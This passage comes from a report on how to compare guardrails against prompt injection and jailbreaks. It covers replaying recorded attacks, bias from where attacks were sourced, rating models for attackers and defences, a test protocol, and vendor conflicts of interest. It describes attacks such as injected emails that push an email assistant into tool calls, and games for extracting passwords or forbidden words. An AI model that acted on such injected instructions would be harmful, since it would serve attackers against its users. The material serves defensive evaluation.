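Replaying recorded attacks against every defence removes the effect of attackers choosing their targets. Each Gandalf player had sent each attack to only one defence, so Pfister and colleagues took the last prompt from every C-level session in two of the applications and sent it to all three C defences. They left out prompts that level B's short instruction already stopped. Of the remaining attacks, only 14.5% were blocked by all three defences, while 87% were blocked by at least one, so the defences evidently missed different attacks.

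When defences are tested on the same attacks, a company can use the results to design a combination as well as to choose the best single defence. A rule that blocks a message when any of the three defences flags it would stop 87% of these attacks and let 62% of the borderline requests through. A rule that blocks only when all three flag it would stop 15% and let 99% through. At λ = ½, the first rule scores 0.75 and the second 0.57. Pfister and colleagues tried every possible rule and found one of intermediate strictness that scores 0.79. They chose and scored it on the same data, which included only 60 borderline requests, so it would probably do a little worse on new traffic.

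Replay also changed what counted as a success. In the game, a player proves a break by typing in the password. Replayed prompts have no player to do this, so the team searched the answers for refusal phrases instead. When they later replayed the attacks on GPT-4o, many answers contained no refusal phrase but did not reveal the password either. The 87% is therefore the share of attacks that drew a refusal, and the share that failed may be higher.

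### How the source of the attacks biases a replay

Many replay collections, including Dziemian and colleagues' set of 2,679 attacks, contain only attacks that once succeeded. A guardrail has already missed any attack that succeeded against it, so replaying that attack adds no information about the guardrail and puts it at a disadvantage against the others.

Suppose guardrails G₁ and G₂ for the email assistant are equally good, and each catches 60% of the attacks that people develop against the other. Attackers found 900 newsletters that got past G₁ and 100 that got past G₂, only because more people chose to attack G₁. A tester now replays all 1,000 newsletters.

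| | Catches of the 900 found against G₁ | Catches of the 100 found against G₂ | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | 0 | 60 | 6% |
| G₂ | 540 | 0 | 54% |

G₂ looks nine times as good. The bias is usually smaller for models, because a model can respond differently when an attack is repeated. In Dziemian and colleagues' replay, many attacks failed when the team reran them on the model they had originally broken. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so it will again miss every attack that got past it the first time.

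The tester could leave each guardrail's own attacks out of its score. Both guardrails would then correctly score 60%, but on different newsletters, which rules out a paired test. It is better to drop both sets and use attacks that people found against the bare model or a third guardrail. Attacks found against older versions of G₁ and G₂ should count as attacks found against the current ones, since the old and new versions probably miss the same attacks.

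The remaining sources need balancing. Suppose 900 attacks were recorded against a weak model and 100 against a strong one, and a guardrail catches 95% of the first group and 50% of the second. Its detection rate is 90.5% overall, but 72.5% if the two groups count equally. The overall rate depends on how many attacks people happened to record against the weak model. Equal weights also give more influence to attacks on robust models, which CAISI notes are the most likely to work elsewhere. Similarly, limiting the number of attacks from each person keeps one attacker with 63 versions of an idea from dominating the result.

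However, if attackers found 900 ways past G₁ because it was weak, not because it was popular, excluding those attacks removes the best evidence of its weakness. Only a live test can show which explanation is right.

### Recording the attacks that a guardrail stopped

LLMail-Inject avoids much of this bias because its assistant processed each email even when a defence had flagged it, so the organisers know which blocked attacks would otherwise have worked. Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions, about 3,000, got past the defence and did everything the level required. But the replay could use 25,323 first-phase attacks that made the assistant call its email tool, whether or not a defence had caught them.

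In these records, about 34,000 of the 183,000 detected submissions made the assistant call the tool (19%), compared with 7,200 of the 180,000 undetected ones (4%). An email disguised well enough to evade a detector is apparently less likely to make the model call the tool. Attacks written for a bare model are therefore probably easier to catch than those written for a guarded one, so replaying bare-model attacks will tend to overstate the robustness of every guardrail.

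In the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. The table gives, for five of the detectors, the share of attacks each one caught in the replay.

| Detector | First-phase attacks (25,323) | Second-phase attacks (3,688) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield, first version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Prompt Shield, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker on the model Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
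| TaskTracker on the model Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Prompted language model | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The two best detectors changed places after the first phase, so a buyer who looked only at that phase would have chosen the prompted language model. It let through 3.5% of the later attacks, while TaskTracker on Phi-4 let through 0.2%. Testers should therefore hold out the most recent attacks and report them separately. This also helps against contamination, because a guardrail can't have trained on attacks that didn't exist yet. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting their data by team as well as by phase, so that near-copies of one team's attack don't appear in both the training and test sets.

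None of these detectors blocked any of the synthetic benign emails at the settings used for the replay. This matches their false positive rates more closely than "below 5%" does, but still loosely. If there were 300 such emails, as in the original calibration, a detector that blocked none of them could have an actual false positive rate of up to 1%.

Even a well-balanced replay can't adapt to a defence, so it only shows which guardrail copes better with attacks that are already circulating.

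### Rating attackers and defences together

When attackers have chosen their own targets, a statistical model can separate their skill from the strength of what they attacked. The simplest version resembles the ratings of chess players. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds,

log(p / (1 − p)) = attacker's skill − defence's strength − scenario's difficulty.

This is the hierarchical model from the section on sample sizes with the signs reversed, so that a higher score means a stronger defence. Suppose Ana, an expert, and Ben, a beginner, attack two guardrails in the same scenario.

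| | G₁ | G₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's breaks | 80 of 400 (20%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Ben's breaks | 5 of 105 (4.8%) | 40 of 440 (9.1%) |
| Total | 85 of 505 (16.8%) | 60 of 500 (12.0%) |

G₁ is the stronger guardrail, because Ana and Ben each broke it in a smaller share of attempts than G₂. G₂ looks stronger in the totals only because Ana, the more skilled attacker, spent most of her attempts on G₁. Ana had one break for every four failures against G₁ and one for every two against G₂, so her odds were 1 to 4 and 1 to 2. Ben's were 1 to 20 and 1 to 10. G₁ halves the odds for both of them, so its strength is higher by the logarithm of 2, or 0.69. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so we can set G₂'s strength and the scenario's difficulty to zero. Ana's skill is then log(1/2) = −0.69 and Ben's is log(1/10) = −2.30.

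These scores reproduce all four success rates in the table, and they can also predict rates for pairings that weren't tested. If Cleo attacked only G₂ and succeeded half the time, her skill is 0, and the model predicts that she would succeed against G₁ a third of the time. Buyers will find the scores easiest to read when they are converted back into success rates for a common group of attackers. If Ana and Ben count equally, the rate is 12.4% against G₁ and 21.2% against G₂.

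The method works only if the attackers overlap. If Ana had attacked only G₁ and Ben only G₂, the records would show 20% and 9.1%, and nobody could tell whether G₁ was weak or Ana was good. The same problem arises if each defence has its own scenarios. In general, a chain of shared attackers has to connect every pair of defences. A chain that runs through one person is enough for the calculation, but the ranking then depends on how that person happened to perform.

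Debenedetti and colleagues' contest had plenty of overlap. The 65 attacking teams each attacked 18 of the 44 defences on average, covering 1,186 of the 2,860 possible pairs. In LLMail-Inject, the winning team was a single person who solved 36 levels, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the Winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025). Organisers can also design a contest to have overlap. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes tournaments in which five university teams' automated attackers competed against coding assistants built by five other teams. If every attacker meets every defender, the 25 pairings are easily enough to estimate a score for each of the ten teams.

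### Where rating models have been tried

LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) introduces a game that uses such a model. LMSYS is the research group that started Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. In the game, players try to make a model say a particular forbidden word, and the chance that a player wins is

e^(player) / (e^(player) + e^(model + word)),

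which is the formula above in another form, with the word as the scenario. LMSYS could have given each combination of model and word its own rating. With 20 models and 50 words, this would mean 1,000 ratings, while the additive version needs only 70 for the same combinations and so gets by with much less data.

The game ranked models, players and words, but the same method could rank guardrails. A tester could divide the strength of a defended system into one score for the model and one for the guardrail. Eight guardrails and ten models would then need only 18 scores to estimate the strength of all 80 combinations. This assumes that a guardrail adds the same strength to every model. Wang and colleagues' results for Llama 3 and Vicuna suggest that it often doesn't, so the tester should check the predictions against some combinations left out of the calculation.

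Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe two ways to calculate such scores in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. The online version, which RedTeam Arena used, adjusts the scores after each round. It can follow a defence that changes during the contest, but its scores never settle on a final value. The batch version uses all rounds at once and is better when the defences stay fixed. Angelopoulos and colleagues also add a penalty for extreme scores, which keeps the score of a guardrail that nobody broke from being infinite. That score still depends partly on the size of the penalty, so the order of several unbroken guardrails means little.

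A bigger limitation is that giving each defence one strength score implies that defences rank in the same order against every kind of attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* tested 30 attack methods on ten models. Success rates against GPT-5.1 averaged 29.5% but ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the method. Against the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the average was 9%, but half of the methods never succeeded and one succeeded 82% of the time. Testers can add a term for each pair of defence and attack type if they have enough data to estimate it.

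The formula also treats skill as fixed, although attackers learn. If most people attack G₁ first and G₂ later, G₁ will look stronger than it is. A term for the number of earlier attempts can partly correct for this, but no term can correct for motives that the arena didn't record. For example, someone may save G₁ for the days when they have a promising idea, which will make G₁ look weaker than it is. Random assignment is the only one of the three designs that deals with this problem.

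### A protocol for choosing between two guardrails

The three designs work best together. Suppose the company behind the email assistant has to choose between G₁ and G₂. A fair comparison could go as follows:

1. Fix the base model, its system prompt, the tools and the scenarios, and include the model without any guardrail as a third condition.
2. Set both guardrails to a false positive rate of 1% on one sample of the company's own benign emails, and check the rate on a second sample.
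3. Replay the same recorded attacks in all three conditions.
4. Let live attackers loose on all three conditions in random order, with the same number of attempts on each.
5. Estimate the guardrails' strengths from the live data with a rating model, and report the results by scenario and type of attack.

If only one of the products can be adjusted, the company can set it to match the other's false positive rate. If neither can be adjusted, the company should report both error rates and accept that it may not be able to tell which product is better.

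The replay should use attacks that are newer than both guardrails' last updates and that nobody developed against G₁ or G₂. Because the bare model faces the same attacks, the company can calculate each guardrail's marginal protection. It can compare the two guardrails attack by attack with McNemar's test. A replay takes few resources, so the company can also use it to eliminate weak candidates before the live test.

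For the live test, suppose the company recruits 120 attackers and gives each of them 50 attempts per condition, for a total of 18,000 attempts. The three conditions can be ordered in six ways, so 20 attackers get each order. Everyone moves on after 50 attempts, successful or not, which avoids the problem with Gandalf's later levels, where only attackers who had beaten the earlier levels remained. The attackers don't learn which product they are facing, they get the same feedback from both, and a break earns the same prize on either.

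Suppose 30 of the 120 attackers beat G₁, 45 beat G₂, and 20 beat both. Then 10 beat only G₁ and 25 beat only G₂. If the guardrails were equally good, a gap that large would arise about 1% of the time, so the company has fairly strong evidence for G₁. It should also compare the 40 people who faced G₁ first with the 40 who faced G₂ first. They had no practice on the other conditions, so a result in the same direction would show that G₁'s advantage doesn't come from what people learned in earlier conditions.

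Contests and automated tests have already set equal budgets for attackers. Debenedetti and colleagues gave every team $20 of credit for the models and limited the number of scored attempts. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a test for the developer Reflection in which Gray Swan ran its automated attacker, Shade, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. An automated attacker makes the live test much cheaper, though it may miss attacks that people would find.

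Fixed budgets also define what counts as an attempt. When Cunningham and colleagues counted red-team queries to Anthropic's classifiers, they included only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. This filter is sensible for one system but could distort a comparison between two. A lenient guardrail refuses less, so fewer of its attackers would pass the 5% mark and its breaks would be divided by fewer queries.

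The replay and the live test may favour different guardrails. A small firm that mostly expects recycled attacks could reasonably rely on the replay, while a bank that expects people to study its defences should give more weight to the live test.

### When the arena's operator sells a guardrail

The best attack data often belongs to companies that sell defences. Gray Swan runs the largest arena and also sells Cygnal, a guardrail that inspects prompts, responses and tool calls. *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats*, published by Gray Swan, says that Cygnal learns from the attacks of more than 23,000 red-teamers and has the lowest bypass rate in the industry. Gray Swan's home page also claims the highest block rate and lowest false positive rate on the market. Gray Swan gives no figures for these rates, names no competitors and doesn't describe the benign traffic, so a buyer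 can't check the claims.

Training on arena attacks is legitimate and may well make Cygnal better at stopping real attacks, which is what customers pay for. But using attacks from the same arena to compare Cygnal with its rivals is a problem. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, all against the open-weight model Qwen. A rival guardrail company can ask for an evaluation on the replay set but can't train on most of the attacks.

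Tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, would have the same flaw. Gray Swan's *Close the AI Attack Surface* promises customers that "Every vulnerability Shade finds becomes a defense Cygnal enforces", and the arena's attacks help train both. If Shade attacked Cygnal and a competitor with equal budgets, Cygnal would have an advantage that it might not have against other attackers.

An operator also chooses the scenarios, sets the rules and appoints the judges. Gray Swan sponsors the arena, and under its terms the judges' decisions are final. Its financial interest in the outcome is growing too, as it has raised $40 million to expand its business with companies, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. There is no evidence that this has affected its rankings of models, in which Cygnal wasn't a contestant. Many of the developers it ranks are its customers, which is a separate conflict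 of interest, but one that gives it reasons to favour several competing developers at once. A Gray Swan ranking of guardrails would be harder to trust because Cygnal is its own product.

Other companies are in a similar position. Lakera runs Gandalf and sells Lakera Guard, although its randomised experiment tested only defences built for the game. The security company CrowdStrike promotes its own category of AI security products in *Agents of Chaos*, which announces a contest with $100,000 in prizes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guardrail whose makers run an open contest in weekly cycles. People attack the guardrail for four days, then the makers spend three days retraining it on the attacks that worked. This is probably a good way to improve a product, but the guardrail will have trained on every successful attack in the archive except the latest week's.

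LLMail-Inject shows how an operator can earn some trust. Microsoft helped organise the contest, and its own Prompt Shield was the weakest detector. Microsoft wouldn't release that classifier, but the organisers published its verdict on every submission, along with the code and settings of the other defences. Anyone can therefore recalculate the comparison and check whether a different choice of attacks would change it.

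When a comparison includes the arena operator's own guardrail, an outside tester should run it with attacks collected after the operator last updated the guardrail, preferably from people who don't take part in the operator's arena. Publishing the verdicts isn't enough, because readers can't tell from them what the guardrail was trained on. Cygnal suits such a test because, according to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, it returns a score between 0 and 1, so the tester can set it to the same false positive rate as its rivals. CAISI could be a candidate for the tester, since it helped design the analysis of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, receives the data, and doesn't sell a guardrail.
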